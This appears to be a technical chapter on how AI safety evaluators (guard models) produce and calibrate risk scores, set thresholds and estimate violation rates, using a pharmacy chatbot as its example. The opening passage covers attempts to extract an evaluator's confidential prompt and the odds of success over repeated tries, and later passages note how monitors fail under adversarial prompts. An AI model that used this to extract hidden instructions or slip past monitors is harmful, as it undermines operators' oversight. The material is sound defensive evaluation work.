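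An evaluator can reveal a confidential policy. Its rationale may quote the rule it applies, and anyone with access to the logs may be able to read the full prompt. OpenAI tested how well the gpt-oss-safeguard models keep their instructions secret when a user tries to obtain the exact text. The larger model scored 0.993, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.832 for the gpt-oss model it was built from. The smaller model scored 0.867, slightly below the 0.881 of the gpt-oss model it was built from. In a related test with a password in the system message, the larger model scored 1.000 and the smaller one 0.930.

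OpenAI ran these tests in chat, where the user writes to the model and reads its reply, although it doesn't recommend using the models this way. In the pharmacy's system, the evaluator receives the customer's text as material to judge, and the customer doesn't normally see what the evaluator writes. The risk should therefore be lower than in the tests, unless the pharmacy shows customers the rationale. But the main test covered only the exact text, and a paraphrase of a secret rule may be just as useful to an attacker.

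A high score also offers less protection against someone who keeps trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a score of 0.993 would mean about a 50% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. With a score of 0.867, it would take only five attempts to reach about the same chance. Real attempts aren't independent, so these figures are only rough, but they show why the pharmacy shouldn't put anything in the evaluator's prompt that would be dangerous to reveal.

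Thresholds are easier to protect than rules because the evaluator doesn't need them. It can return a score for separate software to compare with the threshold, so it has no threshold to disclose. The software can also count the tablets in a request and apply the limit of 30, which leaves only the publishable rules in the prompt.

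## What a risk score measures and how it is produced

A risk score is a number or level that an evaluator reports in place of a yes-or-no verdict, or beside one. If the pharmacy's evaluator gives an output a score of 0.7, the number could describe any of four quantities:

- Probability: the output has a 70% chance of breaking the policy.
- Severity: a violation, if there is one, would do 0.7 units of harm on the pharmacy's scale.
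- Confidence: the evaluator is 70% sure of its verdict, whichever verdict that is.
- Human disagreement: 70% of trained reviewers would object to the output.

### How the four quantities come apart

Probability and confidence are easy to confuse because they are equal when the verdict is "violation", but when it is "no violation", confidence rises as the probability of a violation falls. If *p* is the probability of a violation and the evaluator chooses the likelier verdict, its confidence is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. An output with a 5% chance of breaking the policy therefore passes with a confidence of 0.95. Software that treated this number as the probability of a violation would put the most harmless outputs at the top of the pharmacist's queue.

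An output that is less likely to break a rule can still deserve review first if the violation would do more harm. Suppose a pharmacy rates harms so that a harm of 50 is fifty times as bad as a harm of 1. One output has a 90% chance of breaking rule 1 by giving the usual dose of a mild prescription cream, a harm rated 1. Another has a 10% chance of breaking rule 4 by leaving out emergency help after an overdose, a harm rated 50. The expected harm is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the first output and 0.1 × 50 = 5 for the second. A pharmacist with time to read only one should read the second, even though the first is nine times as likely to break a rule.

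Human disagreement differs from probability because more information doesn't always remove it. Pharmacists who have read the whole conversation may still split six to four on whether "I took a few extra last night and I feel odd" describes an overdose. But they would all agree about "Yes, you can take two of those every four hours" once they knew what "those" were.

The labels used to train guard models often hide such disagreement. For *ShieldGemma* (2024), Google had three people rate each example and kept only the majority's answer, so a two-to-one split gets the same label as a unanimous vote. If 60% of all reviewers would object to an output, a majority of three random reviewers will object 64.8% of the time. If 90% would object, the figure is 97.2%. In both cases, a model that perfectly predicted how often the majority objects would overstate the share of reviewers who object.

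### Five ways to obtain a score

| Method | Example | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Relative probability of the verdict words | 0.73 for "unsafe" | Probability of a violation |
| A number the model writes | "8 out of 10" | Whichever quantity the prompt asks for |
| A scale with described levels | Level 2 of 3 | Severity, if the levels describe harm |
| An intermediate category | "Controversial" | Human disagreement, but only roughly |
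| The share of repeated runs that find a violation | 7 runs out of 10 | The evaluator's confidence |

#### The probability of the verdict word

Before a language model writes a word, it gives every possible next word a number called a logit. A higher logit makes the word more likely. If *u* is the logit of "unsafe" and *s* is the logit of "safe", the score is

*p*(unsafe) = exp(*u*) / (exp(*u*) + exp(*s*)).

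The risk score is calculated by applying the softmax formula to two words' logits, *u* and *s*. With *u* = 2 and *s* = 1, the score is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Only the difference between the logits matters, so logits of 12 and 11 give the same score.

The formula ignores the probability of every word other than the two labels. If "unsafe" has a probability of 30%, "safe" has 10%, and other words share the remaining 60%, the score is still 0.75. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this problem by writing the start of the model's answer for it, up to the label. The probabilities of the two labels then usually add up to almost 1.

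ShieldGemma produces a separate score for each type of harm, and its developers use the highest as the overall score. That score can be far below the probability that an output breaks at least one rule. If each of the pharmacy's four rules had an independent 30% chance of being broken, the highest score would be 0.3, but the chance of at least one violation would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%.

The score can also reflect the model's preference for a particular word or letter. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared general-purpose and guard models, and had the general-purpose models answer "(A)" to flag an item or "(B)" to pass it. Swapping the letters reversed the model's main type of error in four of 12 model-benchmark combinations. On moral judgments, for example, OLMo-2-7B flagged 3% of the acceptable actions and missed 80% of the wrong ones when "(A)" meant flag. With the letters swapped, it flagged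 73% of the acceptable actions and missed 2% of the wrong ones.

Some companies don't reveal these probabilities. Hu could not obtain them for GPT-5.4-mini and had to use the confidence stated in the model's written output.

#### A number the model writes

A model can write a risk score as part of its output, even when its provider does not expose token probabilities. In *FlexGuard* (2026), for example, the model writes a numeric risk score along with the category of harm. The prompt should specify what the score measures, because "rate the risk from 1 to 10" could mean probability, severity or a mixture of both.

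Confidence scores that a model writes out as numbers are too coarse for an operator who can tolerate few false alarms. Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, for a label and a confidence from 0 to 100, then measured recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. When the model answered without reasoning, average recall was 30.6% using its word probabilities and 10.0% using the written numbers. With the written numbers, recall was zero on five of the nine test sets.

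The two kinds of score mostly ranked the examples similarly, but a model that writes its score as a number uses only a few values, which limits the false alarm rates an operator can choose. If the operator wants to flag only 1% of compliant outputs, but the model writes "95" for 3% of them and never writes anything higher, a threshold of 95 flags three times too many and a threshold of 96 flags nothing at all, including violations.

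#### A scale with described levels

Describing each level in words gives a written number a more definite meaning. For rule 1, the pharmacy could use this scale:

- 0: The answer gives no personal dose.
- 1: The answer gives the dose on the label as personal advice.
- 2: The answer goes beyond the label but is unlikely to cause lasting harm.
- 3: The answer could cause serious injury.

These levels describe severity, so an evaluator can't use them to express doubt. If it thinks an answer is either harmless or very dangerous, it might compromise by choosing level 1 or 2, even though it believes both are wrong. The pharmacy can avoid this by asking for the probability of each level. If level 0 has a probability of 90% and level 3 has 10%, and the pharmacy rates their harm at 0 and 50, the expected harm is again 5. The pharmacy can't use the level numbers as harm ratings, because level 3 isn't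 necessarily three times as bad as level 1.

Words such as "low" and "high" can refer to probability thresholds rather than severity. In *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025), the low, medium and high settings are thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on the probability of the word "unsafe".

#### Qwen3Guard's intermediate category

Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", between "safe" and "unsafe". *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* calls it a level of severity but defines it as content whose harmfulness may depend on the context or the application. By that definition, a potentially deadly answer could be "controversial" and a mild insult "unsafe", if people disagreed about the answer but everyone agreed that the insult was a violation.

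The Qwen Team had few examples of controversial content, so it used models to assign the "controversial" label. It split the training data in half and trained a strict and a loose model on each half by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the half it had not seen, and items on which the two models disagreed became "controversial". The team describes the ratios inconsistently, reporting that extra safe examples make a model more permissive but also that it used them to train the strict model. Because the label comes from disagreement between models rather than human votes, it mainly shows that an output is close to the line the models have learned.

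An operator can count a "controversial" verdict as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Which mode scores better depends on the policy used to label the test data. For the largest Qwen3Guard, switching from strict to loose mode raised F1 on ToxicChat prompts from 68.9 to 82.8 but lowered it on the Aegis benchmark from 91.4 to 76.0. The reported average of 90.0 on English prompts uses the better mode for each benchmark. If either mode is used for every benchmark, the published scores average about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a competing guard.

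Wang and Li object that an operator has to accept the whole middle category, reject it, or send it to people for review, which is expensive. They prefer a continuous score, which their own product provides. Their objection is fair. However, Lek and colleagues obtained unsafe probabilities from Qwen3Guard, and these ranked outputs better than those of any other guard they tested. This contradicts Wang and Li's claim that Qwen3Guard can't provide a continuous score because it writes its verdict as structured text.

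#### The share of repeated runs

The pharmacy could run the evaluator ten times on the same output and report a score of 0.7 if seven runs find a violation. If the evaluator gives its verdict without reasoning, this uses a lot of compute to estimate the probability of the verdict word. The estimate is also imprecise, since an evaluator with a 70% chance of finding a violation on each run will often find one in only five or six of the ten.

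Repeating an evaluation adds more information when each run produces different reasoning, but the runs may still share the same mistake. Hu compared three ways of identifying likely errors: word probabilities, written confidence and agreement among five runs. Word probabilities worked best for all six general-purpose models, and agreement was the weakest for five of them. An evaluator's agreement with itself is not evidence that people would agree, because every run comes from the same model.

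### Calibration

A probability score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that about 70% of outputs scored 0.7 are violations. Most studies apply the same idea to confidence. For every level of confidence *c*, they require

*P*(the verdict is correct | confidence = *c*) = *c*.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far an evaluator falls short of this. It groups verdicts into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts in each bin, and averages the gaps:

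ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of verdicts in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Here is an example with 100 verdicts.

| Average confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0, which is 0.09. This evaluator is overconfident, mostly when it is nearly certain. However, a test this small is unreliable because chance alone would typically change the number of correct verdicts in the last row by about two, creating a gap of 0.1 even for a perfectly calibrated evaluator.

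#### Why calibration is not enough

Calibration is different from ranking, which means giving violations higher scores than compliant outputs. Because 2% of the pharmacy's outputs are violations, an evaluator that scored every output 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the violations. An evaluator that scored every violation 0.6 and every compliant output 0.55 would rank them perfectly but be very poorly calibrated.

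In real models too, the one with the lower expected calibration error (ECE) can have confidence scores that are a worse guide to which of its verdicts are wrong. Among the five smaller general-purpose models that Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, at 12.7%, but it missed 54% of harmful content. Setting aside the least confident half of its verdicts reduced its error rate only from 32.2% to 24.7%. Gemma-2-9B had a higher ECE, at 16.8%, but the same procedure halved its error rate, from 17.3% to 8.4%.

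An average can also hide large errors on one kind of content. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, because it confidently flagged most of the harmless items too.

#### Correcting the scores

The standard correction for overconfidence, temperature scaling, divides the difference between the two logits by a number *T*, which the operator chooses using labelled examples. If the difference is 4, the uncorrected score is 0.98. With *T* = 4, it falls to 0.73. In Hu's tests, the best values of *T* for the general-purpose models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and the correction reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. For Mistral-7B, ECE fell from 19.8% to 3.5%.

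Temperature scaling does not change the order of the scores or which ones are above 0.5, so Llama-3.1-8B would still flag 85% of harmless content after the correction, though with less confidence.

Hu found that written confidence was better calibrated than uncorrected word probabilities for all six models. After temperature scaling, however, the word probabilities had the lower ECE for five of the six. An operator who has the word probabilities and some labelled examples therefore has little reason to ask for a written number.

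A score that is calibrated on a test set may still be far off in use, because the base rate is different. About half of Hu's items were harmful, compared with 2% of the pharmacy's outputs. For a score *p* that is calibrated on a balanced test, the odds of a violation at base rate *b* are

[*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [*b* / (1 − *b*)],

provided that the violations and compliant outputs otherwise resemble those in the test. At a base rate of 2%, a score of 0.9 gives odds of 9 × 2/98, or a probability of only about 16%. The pharmacy should therefore calibrate the evaluator on a random sample of its own outputs or make this adjustment.

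### How reasoning pushes scores to the extremes

Reasoning can remove much of the information in a score even when the verdict is accurate. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares ResponseGuard, a guard for text and images released in July 2026, with a reasoning guard, GuardReasoner-VL-3B. ResponseGuard reads the request, the response and any image once and returns only the probability that the response is harmful. It took 68 milliseconds per verdict, while the reasoning guard took about ten seconds, and its F1 on responses was slightly higher (77.3 versus 76.6).

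ResponseGuard's expected calibration error was 4.3%, and temperature scaling reduced it to 1.5%. By contrast, 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one. When Na limited the false positive rate to 1%, the reasoning guard's recall fell to about a tenth of its previous level.

Na doesn't give ResponseGuard's recall at that limit, but *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, a companion study of text guards, reports recall for both guards in a similar comparison. At a 1% false positive rate, a guard trained only on labels found 44.8% of the harmful content, and a reasoning guard found 10.1%.

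These guards also differ in their design. Chegini and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running the same trained guard, based on Llama-3-8B, with and without reasoning. At a 1% false positive rate, recall fell from 40.0% without reasoning to 13.8% with it. Reasoning generally improved accuracy in their experiments, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would miss the drop in recall.

#### Why the verdict word becomes certain

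A reasoning guard writes its verdict after reasoning that usually ends in a clear conclusion. If the reasoning ends with "the answer gives a personal dose, so it breaks rule 1", the next word is almost certain to be "unsafe". The probability of that word measures how well the verdict fits the reasoning and no longer reflects any doubt about the output.

Write *x* for the output, *r* for the reasoning and *v* for the verdict. The operator wants to know *p*(*v* | *x*), but a single run provides *p*(*v* | *x*, *r*). The two are related by

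*p*(*v* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*r* | *x*) × *p*(*v* | *x*, *r*),

where the sum covers every passage of reasoning the guard might write. If 70% of those passages would end in "unsafe", the average is about 0.7, but each run reports a score near zero or one.

Chegini and colleagues tracked this change by stopping the reasoning after each token and reading the probability of "unsafe" at that point. For one harmless message, the probability rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning continued. The average over many false alarms rose similarly. Some of that rise was inevitable because the researchers selected cases that ended in a wrong "unsafe" verdict, but the selection doesn't explain why the final scores were so close to certainty.

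In the companion study of text guards, a simple classifier that read the guard's internal state was about as confident early in the reasoning as at the end, which supports that study's view that the guard decides before it reasons. Chegini and colleagues instead found that confidence rose steeply. The effect on the score is the same whether the reasoning produces the decision or only justifies it, because the verdict is settled by the time the guard writes it.

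#### Why rescaling doesn't help

Temperature scaling can't restore recall at a strict false-positive rate, because recall at that rate depends only on the order of the scores, which temperature scaling doesn't change. Of the pharmacy's 10,000 outputs, the evaluator flags 180 of the 200 violations and 490 of the 9,800 compliant outputs. If all 670 flagged outputs have practically the same score, the pharmacy can't use the scores to choose among them. A false-positive limit of 1% allows 98 false alarms, a fifth of the 490, so the pharmacy can keep only a random fifth of the flagged outputs. It would then catch about 36 violations, and recall would fall from 90% to about 18%.

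Averaging repeated runs could restore some of the missing information, but only if the runs disagree. In Na's test, two runs of the reasoning guard disagreed on just 2.5% of text items and 7.8% of items with images.

Chegini and colleagues had more success averaging the scores from a run with reasoning and a run without it. They tried this on a related task, checking whether answers agreed with a source document. On questions about Covid-19, QwQ-32B's recall at 1% false positives was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% with the average. Reasoning helped here because it produced few false alarms. For safety checks with reasoning, telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%.

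### How well guard models are calibrated

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the first systematic study of guard calibration, tested nine guards on 12 benchmarks and found that most were overconfident. Even the best had an average expected calibration error (ECE) above 10%. In September 2026, Lek and colleagues compared 13 guards, including their own LLaDA-Guard. The table shows the best-calibrated size of each model.

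| Guard model | ECE | Log loss | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.8% | 0.33 | 0.927 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5% | 0.47 | 0.873 |
| WildGuard | 10.9% | 0.48 | 0.927 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 11.8% | 0.35 | 0.906 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 11.9% | 0.40 | 0.877 |
| NemoGuard | 12.6% | 0.50 | 0.906 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.7% | 1.69 | 0.841 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.48 | 0.941 |

The ranking column gives the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Log loss is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the guard assigned to the correct label, so it heavily penalises confident mistakes. A wrong verdict given with 60% confidence has a loss of 0.92, and one given with 99% confidence has a loss of 4.6.

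Qwen3Guard is the best at ranking in the table but the worst calibrated. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard have almost the same ECE, but Llama Guard 4's log loss is more than three times as high, which suggests that it more often gives a wrong answer with near certainty. An operator who uses the scores as probabilities should check both ECE and log loss.

Some of Qwen3Guard's calibration error probably comes from a difference between its policy and the one used to label the test data. Lek and colleagues ran it in strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe. Its expected calibration error was 26.9% on OpenAI's moderation set, where the Qwen Team had found that loose mode worked better, but only 3.2% on a set of chatbot responses. A guard that confidently applies a stricter policy than the labellers did will look overconfident, even if its scores are accurate under that stricter policy.

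Which guard is better calibrated also depends on the test. Llama Guard 3 is better calibrated than WildGuard in the table, but Hu found the opposite, with ECEs of 15.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 9.2% for WildGuard. WildGuard had an advantage because its training data overlapped with one of Hu's benchmarks. All four guards Hu tested were better calibrated than the average general-purpose model, which had an ECE of 20.5%, but the general-purpose models were small and mostly old.

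Calibration can get worse when users attack the system or when the chatbot changes. On prompts designed to defeat safety measures, Liu and colleagues found that WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. Llama Guard 2's ECE was 5.8% on responses from one chatbot and 39.4% on responses from another. If the pharmacy replaces the model behind its chatbot, it should check the evaluator's scores again, even if the evaluator and the policy stay the same.

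## When to use a score and when a yes-or-no decision

The pharmacy's software has to send each output to the customer, block it, or hold it for a pharmacist. Choosing among these actions requires cut-offs, however finely an evaluator grades risk. If the evaluator gives a yes-or-no verdict, the cut-off depends on the policy text and the evaluator's training, so the pharmacy can't adjust it directly. A score lets the pharmacy choose the cut-off and move it without changing the policy or the evaluator.

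A score lets developers adjust the threshold later, which is useful in deployment, where costs and staffing change. In a safety test, however, a developer who has already seen the scores can pick a threshold that makes the model look safe, so developers should fix the threshold before the test.

### Deriving a threshold from costs

Suppose the score is a calibrated probability *p* that the output breaks the policy. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Flagging the output is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so it costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average. Passing it costs *pM* on average. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, which rearranges to

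*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. The common default of 0.5 is right only if the two errors are equally bad. Wang and Li describe a system whose highest preset threshold is 0.7. If the scores are calibrated, that threshold makes sense only for an operator who considers a false alarm more than twice as bad as a miss.

The harm of a missed violation relative to a false alarm can differ from rule to rule. A pharmacy that considers a missed overdose 99 times as bad as a false alarm should set the threshold for rule 4 at 0.01, even if it keeps 0.1 for rule 1.

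The base rate doesn't appear in the formula because a calibrated probability already reflects it. Scores calibrated on a balanced test set need adjusting to the real base rate first. Otherwise, at the pharmacy's base rate of 2%, a threshold of 0.1 would flag outputs with as little as a 0.2% chance of breaking the policy.

#### Why the formula doesn't work for severity

A severity score of 10 out of 100 means that the harm is mild, not that there is a 10% chance of a violation, so the derivation above can't determine the cut-off. The people who write the policy have to choose it, because it sets how much harm the policy permits.

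An operator who has both a probability and an estimate of harm can use the harm as the weight of a miss. If a false alarm has a weight of 1, the threshold is 0.5 for the wrongly recommended skin cream, which has a harm of 1, and 1/51, or about 0.02, for the missed overdose, which has a harm of 50.

Operators can also make the opposite mistake of using a probability threshold to make a policy more or less strict. Suppose a forum that bans insults and threats decides to allow mild insults. Its evaluator gives a mild insult a 0.99 probability of breaking the old policy and a veiled threat 0.6. Raising the threshold to 0.7 lets the threat through and still blocks the insult, because the insult more clearly violates the old policy.

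### FlexBench and FlexGuard

*FlexGuard*, a February 2026 paper from researchers at ByteDance and the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, tests how well guards handle such changes in strictness. Its benchmark, FlexBench, contains 2,000 user prompts and 2,000 prompts with responses, each assigned one of five severity levels: benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. The strict setting counts only benign content as safe, the moderate setting also allows low-severity content, and the loose setting allows moderate-severity content as well.

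To label the items, the researchers had a language model draft a category and a severity level for each one. People corrected the drafts in two rounds, and a senior annotator settled the remaining disagreements. This raised output from about 25 items per person per hour to about 90, but the drafts agreed with the human labels on only 69.9% of the prompts and 63.2% of the responses. Annotators who see a draft may be inclined to accept it, so agreement between independent labels could be even lower. The paper reports the same two percentages for another check, in which people labelled 1,000 training items from scratch, so one of the pairs may be a mistake.

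#### How the score is trained

The researchers' own guard, also called FlexGuard, outputs a severity score from 0 to 100. To create training examples, the researchers had a larger model score items from two public datasets, using a description of five severity levels, each covering 20 points. The items already had safe or unsafe labels, which sometimes contradicted the scores. The researchers therefore rescaled the scores of safe items to the range 0 to 40 and those of unsafe items to 40 to 100. For example, a score of 70 became 28 if the item was labeled safe and 82 if it was labeled unsafe.

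This step raised agreement with human labels by about two points, but it also built the old datasets' line between safe and unsafe into the new scale. For example, one unsafe item's score moved from 50, in the moderate range, to 70, in the high range.

FlexGuard, which is based on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, first learned to imitate the larger model's explanations and scores. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for naming the right category and for coming close to the target score. With a target *r* and a prediction *r̂*, the reward for the score was

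2 − 4 × |*r̂* − *r*| / max(*r*, 100 − *r*),

which runs from 2 for an exact match to −2 for the largest possible error. This part of the reward mattered a great deal. Without it, the average F1 on prompts fell from 81.8 to 69.7.

#### Results at three levels of strictness

An operator can set FlexGuard's threshold at 20, 40 or 60, based on the level descriptions, or try every threshold on a small labelled set and keep the one with the highest F1. The table shows F1 for both methods and for four other evaluators. The researchers chose thresholds for the three other guards from labelled data and gave GPT-5 a separate written standard for each setting.

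| Evaluator | Prompts: strict / moderate / loose | Responses: strict / moderate / loose |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 83.0 / 75.2 / 67.1 | 69.2 / 81.2 / 79.5 |
| WildGuard | 78.8 / 74.4 / 59.2 | 66.7 / 54.5 / 74.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.7 / 54.0 / 56.6 | 66.7 / 70.5 / 69.7 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 / 77.6 / 71.3 | 74.1 / 81.3 / 76.9 |
| FlexGuard, fixed thresholds | 80.6 / 83.6 / 76.6 | 75.8 / 83.2 / 77.0 |
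| FlexGuard, data-chosen thresholds | 84.0 / 83.1 / 78.3 | 75.8 / 82.7 / 82.4 |

Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts fell by 19.2% between its best and worst settings, and WildGuard's fell by about 25%. FlexGuard's fell by about 7% with thresholds chosen from data.

Part of every guard's loss under the loose setting comes from the benchmark's mix of items. Half of the items are benign and the other four levels are equally common, so violations make up 50% of the items under the strict setting but only 25% under the loose one. An evaluator's F1 would fall from 84 to 76 even if its recall stayed at 80% and its false-positive rate at 10%. FlexGuard lost less than the other guards on the same items, so its advantage is real, but the absolute losses exaggerate how badly guards handle a change of policy.

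The table also shows why F1 is a poor guide to choosing a threshold. An evaluator that flags everything has an F1 of 66.7 when half of the items are violations and 54.5 when 37.5% are. WildGuard has exactly these scores on responses under the strict and moderate settings, and Llama Guard 3 scores 66.7 twice. Choosing thresholds to maximize F1 had apparently set them so low that the guards flagged every item. Choosing them by weighing the harm from false alarms against the harm from missed violations would have revealed the problem, because the operator would have had to count the false alarms.

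FlexGuard also had an advantage because it learned the same severity levels that the benchmark uses. On older public benchmarks, its lead largely disappears. Its average F1 there was 84.0 on prompts, behind a competing guard's 84.4, and 88.3 on responses, ahead of Qwen3Guard's 87.6.

### Recovering the true violation rate from the flags

Once an operator has set a threshold, the share of outputs flagged can be a poor estimate of the share that break the policy. Suppose the pharmacy's evaluator has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, and it checks 100,000 outputs, 1% of which break the policy. It correctly flags 900 of the 1,000 violations and wrongly flags 1,980 of the 99,000 compliant outputs. The flag rate is 2.88%, nearly three times the true violation rate.

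An operator who knows the evaluator's recall *r* and false-positive rate *f* can correct for this. Solving the formula for the measured rate, *m* = *rb* + *f*(1 − *b*), for the true rate *b* gives

*b* = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*) = (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01.

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language model evaluators.

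Every day, Pinterest uses a language model to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company applies the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured violation rate, because false positives outweigh misses when violations are rare. In the pharmacy's example, the false-positive rate is about 70% of the measured violation rate.

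#### When the correction fails

The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimate of the false-positive rate. Suppose the pharmacists arrived at 2% by checking 1,000 compliant outputs. With a sample that size, the margin of error means the real rate could be anywhere from about 1.1% to 2.9%, so the corrected violation rate could be anything from almost zero to 2%. Estimating the false-positive rate to within 0.2 points would take more than 20,000 labelled outputs.

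The pharmacists would have done better to label 1,000 random outputs and count the violations, which would give the rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. A newer method, PPI++, combines the two approaches. It takes the violation rate in the labelled sample and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the evaluator's flag rate on all outputs and its flag rate on the sample. Here it would reduce the margin of error to about 0.5 points, so the evaluator's 100,000 verdicts add little.

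Using a risk score to choose which items people label can yield more information from the same number of labels. Pinterest samples items with high scores and many views more often, then gives each item less weight the more likely it was to be sampled. The share of violations in its labelled samples was 6 to 11 times as high as when sampling by views alone.

The corrected rate can also be negative, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. If the pharmacy's flag rate fell to 1.9% one week, the formula would give about −0.1%. Replacing negative results with zero makes the average estimate too high. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found this bias in simulations where at most 5% of people had been infected and the test's false-positive rate was at least 5%.

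A weak evaluator magnifies any error in the flag rate, because the formula divides by *r* − *f*. If recall is 30% and the false-positive rate is 20%, a one-point error in the flag rate changes the result by ten points. If a weak evaluator flags nothing, the correction can't help. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of evaluators that check AI agents handling transactions, concludes that a flag rate of zero sets no upper limit on the true rate unless people have also checked some outputs.

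An evaluator's error rates on one chatbot's answers may not apply to another's. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid for new data if the evaluator's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this assumption on biology questions answered by two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the evaluator, Mistral Large, rated it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' results with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, because the evaluator was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, ranked the models correctly but overstated the difference.

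#### Reporting the results

Official guidance on these questions is still developing. In its notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST invited comments on a draft until March 2026. Fiedler's checklist is more specific. It says a report should state whether the results are corrected and how, give the evaluator's recall and false-positive rate with confidence intervals, and specify which model's outputs those rates come from. If the evaluator is weak or its error rates differ between models, the report should make a weaker claim rather than use whichever correction gives the most favourable result.

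*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) is a good example of how to report an evaluator's accuracy because it accounts for outputs that the software could not read, which are easy to leave out. Its evaluator made the right pass-or-fail decision on 92.8% of the 180 responses it scored. Accuracy on all 210 responses was 79.5%, counting the unreadable outputs as errors.

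### The case for yes-or-no verdicts

People can check a yes-or-no verdict on a named rule. If the evaluator reports that the second sentence breaks rule 1, a reader can compare the sentence with the rule and dispute the result. A score of 62 with a threshold of 60 is much harder to dispute. *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) grades five safety criteria separately as met or not met and adds up the results, so that anyone can trace a lost point to one criterion.

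Agreement also tends to be higher on yes-or-no questions. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), three trained experts labelled chatbot responses as safe or unsafe, and all agreed on 97.88% of them. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) compared a language model's verdicts with human annotators' verdicts in three Indian languages. The model and the annotators agreed more closely on whether a response was safe (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.84) than on its severity, rated from 1 to 5.

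Reviewers agree more often on yes-or-no decisions than on scores partly because there are fewer possible answers. Two reviewers who choose levels 3 and 4 disagree about severity, but they give the same yes-or-no answer unless the cutoff falls between those levels. The difference in agreement can also be small. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which assessed software specifications, pairs of model judgments agreed 94.1% of the time with two possible verdicts and 92.3% with three.

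#### How written scores bunch and shift

A scale of 0 to 100 is less precise than it looks. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three models score 15,406 chatbot responses in several formats. The models used the 0–100 scale so unevenly that it carried only as much information as 7 to 12 equally used levels. Sometimes a model uses almost none of the available range. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of 15 exam essays either 3.5 or 7.5, although its written explanations were sensible.

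Small differences between scores may also mean little. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) asked five people which of two items was riskier. They confirmed the guard's ordering in 96.6% of pairs whose scores were at least 50 points apart, but in only 34.4% of pairs whose scores were less than five points apart, often because they judged the two items equally risky.

The choice of scale can also change the judgment. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers by the same criteria on 13 numerical scales. After they converted all the scores to a 0–100 range, 14.2% differed by more than ten points from the score on a 0–5 scale. Rounding to the nearest whole number on the 0–5 scale can't explain a difference that large, though ordinary variation between runs may explain some of it. Unusual scales did worst, and on one from 0.74 to 1.48, 24% of the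 scores differed by that much. An operator who needs a written score should therefore use a short, familiar scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that models agreed with people more closely on a 0–5 scale than on a 0–10 or 0–100 scale.

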